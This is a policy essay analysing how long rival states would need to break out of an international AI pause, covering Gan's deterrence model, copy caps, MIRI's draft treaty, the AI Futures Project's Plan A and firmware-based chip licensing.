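*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a global halt to the most advanced AI development. It defines breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out prohibited AI activities. It leaves open how governments could lengthen this time and how long it needs to be, though one method it mentions is dismantling the supply chain for AI chips. In an online discussion of the agenda, a reader doubted that a long pause could survive if countries acted alone. A reply said this depends on how hard dangerous work is and how easily others can see it. If the world got rid of all advanced AI chips, it said, such work would take a long time and be very easy to detect.

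Most of the agenda's examples involve countries that lack the hardware. They include how long China or North Korea would need to make a chip as good as the H100, and how long a state would need to build a hidden data centre. A country that already has the chips and a finished model can skip both steps. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once someone has trained a dangerous system, rules about training matter less and governments have to control inference. Breakout by copying also becomes a problem at that point.

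### A pause set two to three years from danger

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, a supporter of an AI pause proposed borrowing the design of the Iran deal. Negotiators would cap AI capability at a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous AI. Under the proposal, AI is gravely dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or help people carry out attacks with biological weapons.

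A limit just below the dangerous level might leave too little time to catch a violator. The main argument for this is that today's models help to build their successors, so progress may speed up as models improve. If it does, the last fifth of the way to the dangerous level will take less time than the fifth before it.

The two to three years include a large margin for error. The aim is at least one year of actual warning, since institutions act slowly and forecasts of AI progress are poor. Governments can still act if an estimate of three years turns out to be one, but they may not have time if an estimate of one year turns out to be four months.

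Negotiators could reach the target by limiting models, chips or both. In the proposal's example, a pause that allows OpenAI's GPT-6 and a certain number of chips has about the same breakout time as one that allows Anthropic's Fable 5 and twice as many chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority running the pause could order owners to delete their strongest models. If someone published a model above the limit, the authority could reduce the number of chips each owner may hold.

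The JCPOA allowed a similar trade between centrifuges and stored uranium, which negotiators could calculate with a formula. Nobody has such a formula for trading model strength against chips, and the factor of two in the example is a guess.

The proposal's estimates also make its target hard to reach. Its author expects fully self-improving AI in one to two years at the current pace, and thinks the best freely downloadable models are six to eight months behind the best private ones. Deleting the private models would set a violator back by only six to eight months, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Adding that delay to the one to two years gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months. At the lower end, the pause would miss its two-year minimum unless it also cut the number of chips. Inspectors would also have trouble confirming the deletions, because an owner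 could keep a copy on a hidden disk.

The two to three years is also the time needed to reach a more capable model. A violator that only wanted to run more copies of a permitted model would not have to wait. Of the proposal's measures, only the limit on chips would restrain it.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a formal model to calculate breakout time. In the model, two countries have paused the development of more capable AI, and the leader is six months ahead of the follower. Breakout time is how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused.

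The follower makes progress through its own research, at speed *a*, and by picking up methods that the leader has already developed. Gan calls the second process diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G* at the start and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then:

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose that before the pause the follower was six units behind the leader and advancing at the same speed, one unit a month. About 0.8 of each unit came from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to pick up as the gap closes. When the gap has halved, diffusion has halved too, and the follower's speed has fallen to 0.6 units a month. With these numbers, the formula gives 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12 months, to close a six-month gap.

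In Gan's full model, both countries can also keep adding chips during the pause. Their computing power doubles every six months, but neither may use it to make AI more capable. Research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so the follower's potential research speed doubles every year. If it breaks the pause later, it starts from the same place but moves faster. Although a comparison of the two countries' AI models would show no change during the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

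The leader stays ahead if it restarts before the follower catches up:

detection time + time to restart < catch-up time

The same inequality applies to any limit, and here the response is a restart. The leader is also safe if the pause is due to end before the follower could catch up. An inspection system that finds violations within ten months is fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

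Catch-up time shrinks during the pause only because the stock of chips grows. If the agreement also froze the number and quality of chips, a follower would have the same computing power whenever it broke the pause, so in Gan's model catch-up time would stop falling.

The unused chips also matter when a pause ends on schedule. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that these chips could make progress very fast after an agreement ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, describes a case in which this speed lowers the risk. In that case, a lab that resumes with more chips spends less time at each dangerous level, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learned anything about safety during the pause. Finke points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could use its last months to prepare.

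### What it costs to deter a breakout

Inspectors may not find a violation in time, so Gan asks how likely they must be to do so. Gan assumes that if a country is cheating, evidence turns up at random, at an average rate of *m* findings per month. The response window *w* is the catch-up time minus the time needed to restart. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw).

Whether this chance deters a country depends on what it stands to gain. Gan gives each country the same four payoffs:

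- 3.2 for a breakout that nobody answers in time
- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other country advances

These numbers come from assumptions about what governments value and fear. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and development subtracts 0.8. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

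If inspectors find the violation in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race. A country therefore does at least as well by complying if:

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

Rearranging this gives *m* ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383 measures how tempting a breakout is. If the window halves, the countries need twice as many findings per month.

In Gan's example, monitoring that produces *m* findings a month costs each country 27 × *m*, and a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.0556 findings a month, or about one every 18 months. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs each country more than it gains by pausing instead of racing.

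| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Findings the countries would pay for | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.056 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 0.056 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 0.056 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.056 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.056 | no |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the two countries would no longer agree to the monitoring they need. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold until month 31.8 of a planned 36. After that, the pause would end before a follower could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could not hold even at the start.

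A slow response also shortens the time the agreement can remain workable. If the leader can restart immediately, the last workable date is month 18.9. That date moves to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two. It is also month 10.9 if restarting is immediate but computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

The standard of deterrence here is low. With the minimum monitoring, a country that tries to break out still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. It complies only because trying is worth no more to it, on average, than keeping the agreement. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month even on the first day, more than three times the rate the countries would pay for. A government might well want that stricter standard if it suspected its rival was overconfident.

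Agreements between similar countries are even harder. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's baseline price for monitoring, the two countries could never start a pause, though they could at half that price.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents the numbers as an illustration. The paper tests the AI Futures Project's Plan A for a five-year pause, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are that group's judgment. In the model, those two figures imply that diffusion supplied 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, a share nobody has measured. Gan also chose the growth rate of computing power, the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and assumed that every finding is true and public. The leader could break out too, and Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond.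 If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the last workable date can fall from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

The model also treats catching up with the leader as a decisive success. Yet in Gan's own simulation, when a follower breaks out on the first day and overtakes the waiting leader, the leader restarts after the pause and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout benefits the follower in this model only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

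The result also depends heavily on the assumed danger. The AI Futures Project's scenario is much grimmer than the payoffs above. In Gan's simulation of it, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a full 36-month pause carries 2.3 percent. With those figures, a leader that discovered a breakout on the first day would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race less deadly and the threat to restart becomes believable, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

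The month 18.9 figure therefore deserves little weight as a forecast. The relation between the window and the monitoring is more robust because it holds for any payoffs that make cheating tempting.

### Copies instead of capability

Gan models how capable each country's AI is, but not how many copies the country runs. The results below come from extending the paper's formulas to copying and are not Gan's.

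Suppose two states agree to a copy cap and have the same payoffs as before. A breakout succeeds one day after it begins, and the other state can respond instantly. One day is a thirtieth of a month, so deterrence requires:

0.383 ÷ (1/30) ≈ 11.5 findings a month

The states would accept a monitoring level of 0.056, but the cap needs about 200 times that. Even the higher level would catch only about a third of breakouts in time.

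The cap would fail even if states had little to gain from breaking out. If an unanswered breakout were worth 2.6, barely more than the 2.5 from complying, the states would still need 1.9 findings a month, 35 times as many as they would pay for. They could do without monitoring only if a breakout were worth no more than compliance.

Real responses also take time. If they take longer than the breakout, the window is zero and no amount of monitoring deters a violator. The JCPOA's 65-day process for restoring sanctions would be far too slow.

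Withdrawal rules don't close this gap. Many treaties require a country to give notice before it leaves, and Finke reports that most of a sample of 86 agreements require more than four months' notice. Even four months would be ample time to respond to copying, but a country that breaks out in secret gives no notice.

States might instead threaten to sabotage each other's data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a world in which such threats keep AI below a dangerous level. The threats work only if each state can consistently see and sabotage a rival's project before the rival gains a decisive advantage. States might have to be ready to strike within minutes to stop a rival from copying its AI.

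### Automatic meters

In Gan's formula, each additional finding costs the same, which suits human inspectors better than machines. A meter that records what a chip is doing costs money to design and install, but each further reading costs almost nothing. The one-day window requires monitoring about 200 times cheaper than Gan assumes, which seems plausible for a device that takes a reading every minute.

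Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, offers some support. By his rough calculations, inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than about what states already accept for nuclear inspections. But he was considering rules about training, which mechanisms built into the chips would verify. Engineers had yet to make these mechanisms secure and affordable without exposing owners' secrets, and inspectors would still have to visit to check for tampering. A meter for a copy cap would have to count a model's running copies, and Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone could verify rules of this kind today.

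Meters would also miss chips that inspectors don't know about. *Is a Pause Enforceable?*, a summary of Koopmanschap and Barten's research, warns that active concealment could hide even sites larger than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

A larger problem is that a meter speeds up detection but not the response. If the response takes an hour, even an instant alarm would not stop extra copies from starting within 15 minutes.

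The nuclear record can make detection look more adequate than it is, because nuclear programmes are slow enough to give inspectors who miss a secret facility another chance to find it. Baker notes that an early system of nuclear inspections repeatedly missed such facilities, yet every weapons programme involved was either discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

Governments could also automate the response, so that a state's data centres start their own spare copies as soon as the meters report a violation by its rival. This system would have to handle false alarms, which Gan's model leaves out. A thousand sites with one reading a minute produce 1.44 million readings a day. If one reading in a million is wrong, there are about ten false alarms a week. A repeat reading a minute later would remove most random errors, but it would not help with a broken network link or deliberate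 interference.

A false alarm could end the agreement. If it caused one state's system to start 90,000 copies, the other state's meters would correctly report a violation, and its system would start 90,000 more. Both states could be far above the cap within half an hour, although neither had decided to break it. A system that switched off the violator's chips would avoid this escalation, but the states would need to be able to control each other's chips as well as monitor them.

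### Time to use the copies

Extra copies do no harm until they have done some work. If they need time to produce an advantage, others have longer to respond:

effective breakout time = time to start the copies + time to use them

To be in time, others must respond before the violator gains something that a later response cannot take away. Gan takes a similar approach to a pause between two equally capable countries. Either country would be ahead as soon as it secretly resumed work, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of progress is enough, no pause can hold, but if it takes 12 months, a pause can hold until month 12.4.

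Because copying time is close to zero, the result depends on how long it takes to use the copies. The table uses Gan's payoffs and price of monitoring. A copy cap can hold if the monitoring the countries would need is at most 1 times the amount they would pay for.

| Time to use the copies | Findings needed per month, instant response | As a multiple of what the countries would pay for | Same multiple if the response takes 65 days |
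|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11.5 | 207 | no window |
| 10 days | 1.1 | 21 | no window |
| 1 month | 0.38 | 6.9 | no window |
| 3 months | 0.13 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| 6 months | 0.064 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 0.032 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

At these prices, the cap holds only if the copies need most of a year to produce an advantage. If monitoring cost a hundredth as much, every multiple in the table would fall by a factor of 100, and an instant response would be enough whenever the copies needed more than about two days. With a 65-day response, the cap would hold if the copies needed three months or more, but not if they needed only one. Once detection is cheap, the outcome depends on whether others can respond before the copies produce an advantage.

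That time depends on the violator's purpose. A cyberattack might succeed within hours or days. With 100,000 copies, the weapons-design project of a million copy-days would take ten days. Building and testing the weapon could add months, and extra copies might do little to speed that up.

Faster AI research probably falls in between. Under Gan's assumption, a state that put ten times as much computing power into research would progress about 3.2 times as fast, making a year's progress in 3.8 months. That is too short for the cap to hold at Gan's baseline price. At half that price, the cap could hold, but only if others responded within about ten days of a finding.

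Any estimate of how large a research lead would be decisive is speculative. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, and suggests that months might be enough if AI improved itself very fast. Both estimates are forecasts about systems that did not exist when he wrote it.

A rival with about as many spare chips as the violator can start its own copies instead of relying on sanctions. With cheap meters and prepared servers, it could limit the violator's lead to about 15 minutes, probably too little to matter even if the copies needed only a day to produce an advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the stability of agreements by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the race. It concludes that agreements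 based on verification would probably be fairly stable because a defector would struggle to build a large lead, even though sudden defection may be easier under them. That conclusion looks much weaker for a copy cap between states with unequal stocks of spare chips.

Negotiators should also be wary of assuming that a violator would need to run the extra copies for a long time. A violator can do much of the work in advance with its permitted copies, such as mapping a rival's networks or writing a research plan, and start the extra copies only for the last stage.

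The time a state needs to finish a project with the copies also shrinks as it accumulates chips. If its stock doubles every six months, the ten-day design project takes five days after six months and two and a half days after a year. A cap on running copies doesn't slow this, because the state can keep adding spare chips without exceeding the cap.

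## Two draft agreements that control chips

A state needs chips to run copies, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than sessions. Two groups have published detailed plans for agreements, led by the United States and China, that would control chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes a treaty that would stop AI from becoming much more capable. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a scenario built around a recommendation called Plan A, which would let AI keep advancing under joint supervision.

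Both plans matter for a copy cap because they would settle where the chips are, who may inspect them and who can turn them off. Neither plan limits how many copies a party may run.

### MIRI's draft

The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and better chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so without the research rules, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters.

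To enforce the training limits, each country has 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the banned level of training.

The threshold covers memory as well as arithmetic, which addresses a weakness in Epoch AI's version of the H100-equivalent. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips count as 16 H100-equivalents by arithmetic, but they hold 2,256 gigabytes of memory, which is over the draft's limit of 1,280, so an owner could keep only nine of them outside a monitored site.

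Sixteen H100s are also exactly enough to load one copy of the trillion-weight model. Anyone with half a million dollars could therefore run one copy, with 28 long sessions, where no inspector would see it.

Each country must submit a register of its clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, and their serial numbers where these exist. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify that it has been destroyed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only MIRI's draft requires owners to consolidate their chips in monitored facilities.

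Large data centres may stay where they are and remain in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them over the network, as cloud customers already do.

### What the chips could still run

Under the draft, owners can keep running models that exist when the agreement begins, including versions of ChatGPT. Inspectors only have to confirm that a site is running old models and not training new ones. They could use cameras, measure power and heat, or rerun a sample of the work the owner declares. They could also require slow network cables, because training needs much more communication between chips than running a model does. If none of this gives enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off.

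A state could therefore go from 10,000 copies of a permitted model to 100,000 without breaking any rule. Scher and colleagues accept this because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. They add that a more dangerous model would require more invasive controls on inference. Their judgement looks weaker a year later, when about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. An agreement signed now would probably need a rule on what existing models may work on, or how many copies may do that work.

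Slow cables would do little to stop copying. The draft treats servers as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. At that speed, sending the trillion-weight model from one copy to the next takes 320 seconds, so a state could go from 10,000 copies to more than 100,000 in four doublings, which take about 21 minutes. Cable speed makes no difference if every server already has the weights on its own disk.

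The register and the power-off rule would be more useful. With the register, inspectors could calculate the largest number of copies a site could run. They could then require the owner to leave on only as many chips as the permitted copies need. This would turn the copy cap into a cap on chips in use, and checking that a chip is off is much simpler than counting the sessions on a running one.

### How soon a state could restart its chips

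Suppose a state owns one million H100s, runs its permitted copies on 100,000 of them and has switched off the rest. If it then expels the inspectors, the 900,000 idle chips are still in their racks, with cooling and network cables attached, much like Iran's idle centrifuges at Fordow.

Staff have to restore power, replace parts that failed while the site was idle, launch the serving software, and load the weights, which adds minutes. A well-prepared state could probably have most of the chips running within a day. A site that had been off for years might need several days or more for repairs.

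Restoring electricity could be the slowest part of restarting the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, 900,000 H100s need about 1.3 gigawatts. If the grid had begun supplying that power to factories and homes, someone would have to cut them off and engineers would bring the data halls back in stages, both of which a government can order.

The expulsion itself alerts the rival, which then has the whole restart period to respond. A day is still very little time. MIRI's draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, so travel alone could take up half of that day. The state could also refuse to let the inspectors in.

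If two rival states have similar stocks of switched-off chips, one could turn its chips on over the same day as the other, so switching chips off may be enough between them. It gives much less protection to a state with few chips.

### Switching off, moving abroad or destroying

The table compares ways of dealing with the 900,000 spare chips. The delay for stored chips is based on how long CoreWeave has taken to install new ones. Replacing chips would take 20 months if the state could buy them as fast as OpenAI has recently expanded. The last column shows how much time would remain after a 65-day response, the length of the JCPOA's process for restoring sanctions.

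| What happens to the spare chips | Can the owner still use them? | Time to get back to a million working chips | Time left after a 65-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay on, under inspection | yes | minutes to a day | none |
| The owner switches them off in place | no | about a day, or longer after years of disuse | none |
| The owner moves them to a monitored store at home | no | weeks to three months | up to 25 days |
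| The owner moves them abroad | yes, over the network | about 20 months or more | about 18 months |
| The owner destroys them, but chip factories stay open | no | about 20 months or more | about 18 months |
| The owner destroys them and the supply chain closes | no | a decade or more | most of a decade or more |

The decade comes from Scher and colleagues, who considered this option and decided against it. They thought that inspectors could track and monitor chips well enough, and that the world would give up too much by shutting off all AI chips to get a longer breakout time. But they define breakout as building a superintelligence, which also takes research and training. If the danger is many copies of an existing model, a violator has to do little more than restart the chips, so the case for removing chips is stronger than their discussion suggests.

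Destroying chips also achieves less if factories can quickly replace them. AI chips typically last a few years, so some production has to continue. A state that keeps 100,000 chips and replaces a quarter of them each year needs 25,000 new ones. If its factories could make 500,000 a year, they could replace the 900,000 destroyed chips in under two years.

MIRI's draft would address this by letting the agreement's governing council cap annual chip production to prevent a rapid breakout. But a cap on output, like a cap on running copies, leaves unused capacity in place. In the example, the factories run at a twentieth of their capacity, and the state could return them to full production whenever it chose. The council would also have to limit the factories' equipment. The draft partly does this by requiring the council's unanimous approval for any sale of chipmaking equipment.

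An advantage of moving chips abroad is that their owners can still use them. A state whose companies can reach their chips only over a network loses little in normal times, but it cannot keep using them if the host country cuts the connection.

The difficulty is choosing which country hosts the chips. If the United States and China each sent the other 900,000 chips, each would still have a million within its borders and could seize the foreign ones. A third country would be safer if it had no advanced model of its own and let both rivals inspect the site. Even then, its government could seize the chips or come under pressure to favour one side.

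### Firms and states

A government can stop a firm much faster than it can stop another government. Koopmanschap and Barten note that when all the chips in a facility are under control, someone can cut their power from a single point. They treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort if monitoring leaves doubts.

This seems right for a firm. Suppose a firm starts 90,000 extra copies within 15 minutes, inspectors at the site raise the alarm, and the government cuts the power two hours after the first copy starts. The firm gets at most 7,500 copy-days of extra work, less than one percent of the million copy-days in the weapons-design example. A cyberattack might still succeed in that time, so the government would want to cut the power sooner.

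Governments already supervise private sites this closely in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could also take over private chips, if it paid compensation, under its constitutional power to seize property for public use.

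A state that breaks an agreement controls the police, the power grid and access to the data centre, so foreign inspectors can report that the chips are running but cannot keep them switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how rivals would check each other's enforcement or what response should follow a violation. Their confidence that chips can be shut down therefore applies mainly to sites whose government is cooperating.

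The draft allows remote controls that would let the governing council disable chips if it could not verify what they were doing. But the council begins with only two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so either could presumably block an order to disable its own chips. The controls would work best against smaller countries, which are the least likely to own a million chips.

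A company's data centre can also move from one case to the other. If a government takes over the company's chips to break the agreement, a plan that relied on that government to cut the power no longer works.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation for the United States, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the text, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

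The two countries begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips. They then use the records of chip companies and factories to find existing chips, and move these to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5 percent of these existing chips. Equipment to monitor what the chips do would take one or two years to develop.

After that, AI development continues under a shared ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate from the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Any country can use the resulting models, and Alexander describes millions to billions of expert-level AIs at work.

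In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly ten times as many as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. If these were all H100s running the trillion-weight model, they could serve 350 million long sessions.

Few of these chips are spare for the purposes of a copy cap, because companies are using them. About half are doing AI research and development, so a state that moved them to running copies could roughly double the number of copies it runs. The greater danger is that a state could expel the auditors and give forbidden work to the copies it was already running. It would not have to start any new copies, so its breakout time would be only the time it needed to use the existing ones.

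### Why the plan builds more chips

Plan A aims to get most of its progress from additional chips and to hold back improvements in algorithms, because a good algorithm can leak to a secret project but a hundred million chips cannot.

They assume a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world total. Alexander reports their estimate that a project using the untraced chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If research speeds up with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a project with 500,000 chips would need about 14 years to make the progress that a project with the 100 million chips used for open research would make in one year.

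The result depends on the size of the hidden stock. The 80 percent range for what China could divert runs from 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's computing. At the top of that range, with 2.8 million of the 200 million chips, the same year of progress would take only six years. A project lasting a decade, however, would outlast its chips and need replacements from factories that both countries were watching.

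None of this protects against copying. A secret project with the weights of a permitted model could load 31,250 copies of the trillion-weight example onto 500,000 H100s as soon as the site was ready. Those copies would finish the million-copy-day weapons project in 32 days.

The hidden copies would at least be far outnumbered, since the chips in licensed sites could run about 400 copies for every hidden one. If governments had instead destroyed all but two million of the world's chips, the ratio would be about four to one. In an exchange about Plan A, one reply opposed dismantling the chip industry on the grounds that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little in a world full of chips, but might gain a strategic advantage in a world with few. The case for a high cap on warheads is similar.

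### What happens if the agreement collapses

Alexander considers the collapse of the agreement the biggest risk of moving slowly, and he cites New START and the JCPOA as examples. Plan A would keep adding chips throughout the period in which it might fail.

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve, calls these chips "dry tinder". The agreement keeps them out of the research that would lead to superintelligence, but their owners could quickly redirect them to it if the agreement ended. The same accumulation of chips shortens the catch-up time in Gan's model.

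One answer is to restrict chips and let algorithms improve. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor from Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, prefers this version and calls it "Plan A*". He expects that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The project's side replied that this was one of about five plans competitive with its own.

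Restricting chips would leave fewer spare ones for running AI copies, and inspectors would probably find chip limits easier to enforce than limits on algorithmic ideas. However, algorithms could still improve, which would make hidden clusters more dangerous.

Another reader objected that Plan A does too little to stop that kind of progress. If researchers can publish freely, someone may find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controlling large data centres would no longer prevent it. The reader wanted governments to restrict publication, as the United States once did with military radar. The AI Futures Project answered that its plan already includes measures to slow research on algorithms, and that wider secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and could limit the harm.

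A further reply raised a problem with the secrecy. If American and Chinese officials were in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the efficient method. Each could then run it in secret, and neither could check the other, so the agreement would survive only if both feared the result enough to hold back. That seems much harder to achieve than getting both to agree to inspections.

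One critic worried that China would catch up with the permitted level during the pause, so the United States would have given up its lead if the agreement then failed. The authors replied that, in the scenario, there is very high confidence by 2040 that no secret project exists, thanks to lie detectors and better monitoring. This addresses the worry about secret work, but the agreement could still collapse openly. After years of shared research and equal limits, the two countries would then restart from about the same place, with far more chips than they have today.

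### Placing chips within a rival's reach

A large stock of chips is less dangerous if a state would lose most of it by breaking the agreement, because a state that expects this loss has less reason to attempt a breakout. Scher and colleagues give this as one reason to bring chips together in known places, where they are easier to watch and disable.

Suppose a state keeps 100,000 older chips at home and 900,000 newer ones in a third country, where its rival can have the power cut within an hour. The state uses all one million while it complies with the agreement. If it breaks the agreement, it loses the use of nine-tenths of its chips within an hour, even though nobody had to destroy or switch off any beforehand.

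Such a rule could apply only to new chips and still cover most of the stock within a few years. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 200 million H100-equivalents and all the new chips go to exposed sites, 90 percent of the stock will be within a rival's reach even if no old chips move. Older chips also wear out. Plan A would already offer other countries data centres on their territory as a reward for taking part, so some of the exposed sites could be in those countries.

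The rival's threat has to be believable. Asking a third country's grid operator to disconnect a building is a much smaller step than bombing a data centre in China or the United States. A state that doubts its rival would risk a war over 90,000 extra copies might break the agreement anyway.

Exposure also creates some of the danger that Schelling saw in storing warheads away from their missiles, because each side knows what to attack. A state might disable its rival's chips first and keep its own. But the victim could still retaliate by having the attacker's power cut in the same way, provided that the arrangement for doing so did not depend on the AI systems it had just lost. A first strike would therefore gain the attacker less than one that destroyed the victim's means of retaliation.

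By 2029 businesses and hospitals might depend on the exposed chips, and a shutdown triggered by a false alarm would interrupt them all. The parties could require a second confirmation before cutting the power, but that would also give a real violator more time. If the copies could do lasting harm within the hour, the shutdown would come too late to prevent it and could only serve as punishment.

### Chips that nobody has found

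Both plans depend on knowing where the chips are, and the public record is much less complete than Plan A's 98.5 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

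Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. For Plan A's estimate to hold, that number would have to fall to about 300,000. Governments could plausibly reduce it that far, since they can demand sales records, question technicians and use intelligence that outside researchers don't have.

Knowing who owns chips is also not enough to locate them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers facilities with only about 15 percent of the chips, though Epoch concentrated on the biggest sites and did not attempt a full search. Sales records help less when someone has smuggled the chips, a problem serious enough that the Washington think tank CNAS published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

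The limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents for satellite detection comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program classified images of buildings. The program recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. Intelligence agencies may do better, but MIRI's threshold of 16 chips is about 600 times smaller than this limit, and Scher and colleagues concede that it would be challenging to enforce.

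Hidden chips translate into copies as follows, if they are all H100s running the trillion-weight model.

| Hidden chips | Where the number comes from | Loaded copies | Long sessions | Time for a million copy-days of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | size below which satellites may miss a site | 625 | 17,500 | 4.4 years |
| 100,000 | a site that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to conceal | 6,250 | 175,000 | 160 days |
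| 500,000 | the secret project in Plan A | 31,250 | 875,000 | 32 days |
| 1,000,000 | all the chips that may remain unaccounted for | 62,500 | 1,750,000 | 16 days |

One undetected site of 10,000 chips would add 6 percent to a cap of 10,000 loaded copies, a violation small enough for an agreement to tolerate. The last row is an upper bound, because the million missing chips probably belong to many owners, most of them with nothing to hide, and no one actor is likely to control them all.

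These limits matter most when an agreement begins. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a licensed site. A hidden stock would then stop growing and start to wear out. If the agreement came into force after several more years of untracked sales, the hidden stock could be much larger, and inspectors would have to search many more buildings for it.

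## Chips that run only with a renewed licence

In a scheme researchers call offline licensing, each chip would stop working unless an outside authority kept renewing its permission to run. A state could keep every chip at home and still lose the use of them within weeks if the authority stopped sending renewals. The state would not have to give up its hardware, which it would resist, and nobody would have to count running copies, which inspectors can barely do today.

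### How a chip checks its licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version that a chip maker might add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip. It works like this:

1. The owner sends the authority the identity number of each chip.
2. The authority returns a small file for each one, the licence. It names the chip, carries a licence number, and states how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run. The authority signs the file with a secret digital key.
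3. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the file names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has already used. These checks stop an owner from forging licences, sharing one among many chips or using one twice.
4. The chip records the licence number in protected memory, adds the allowance to a meter, and counts down as it runs.
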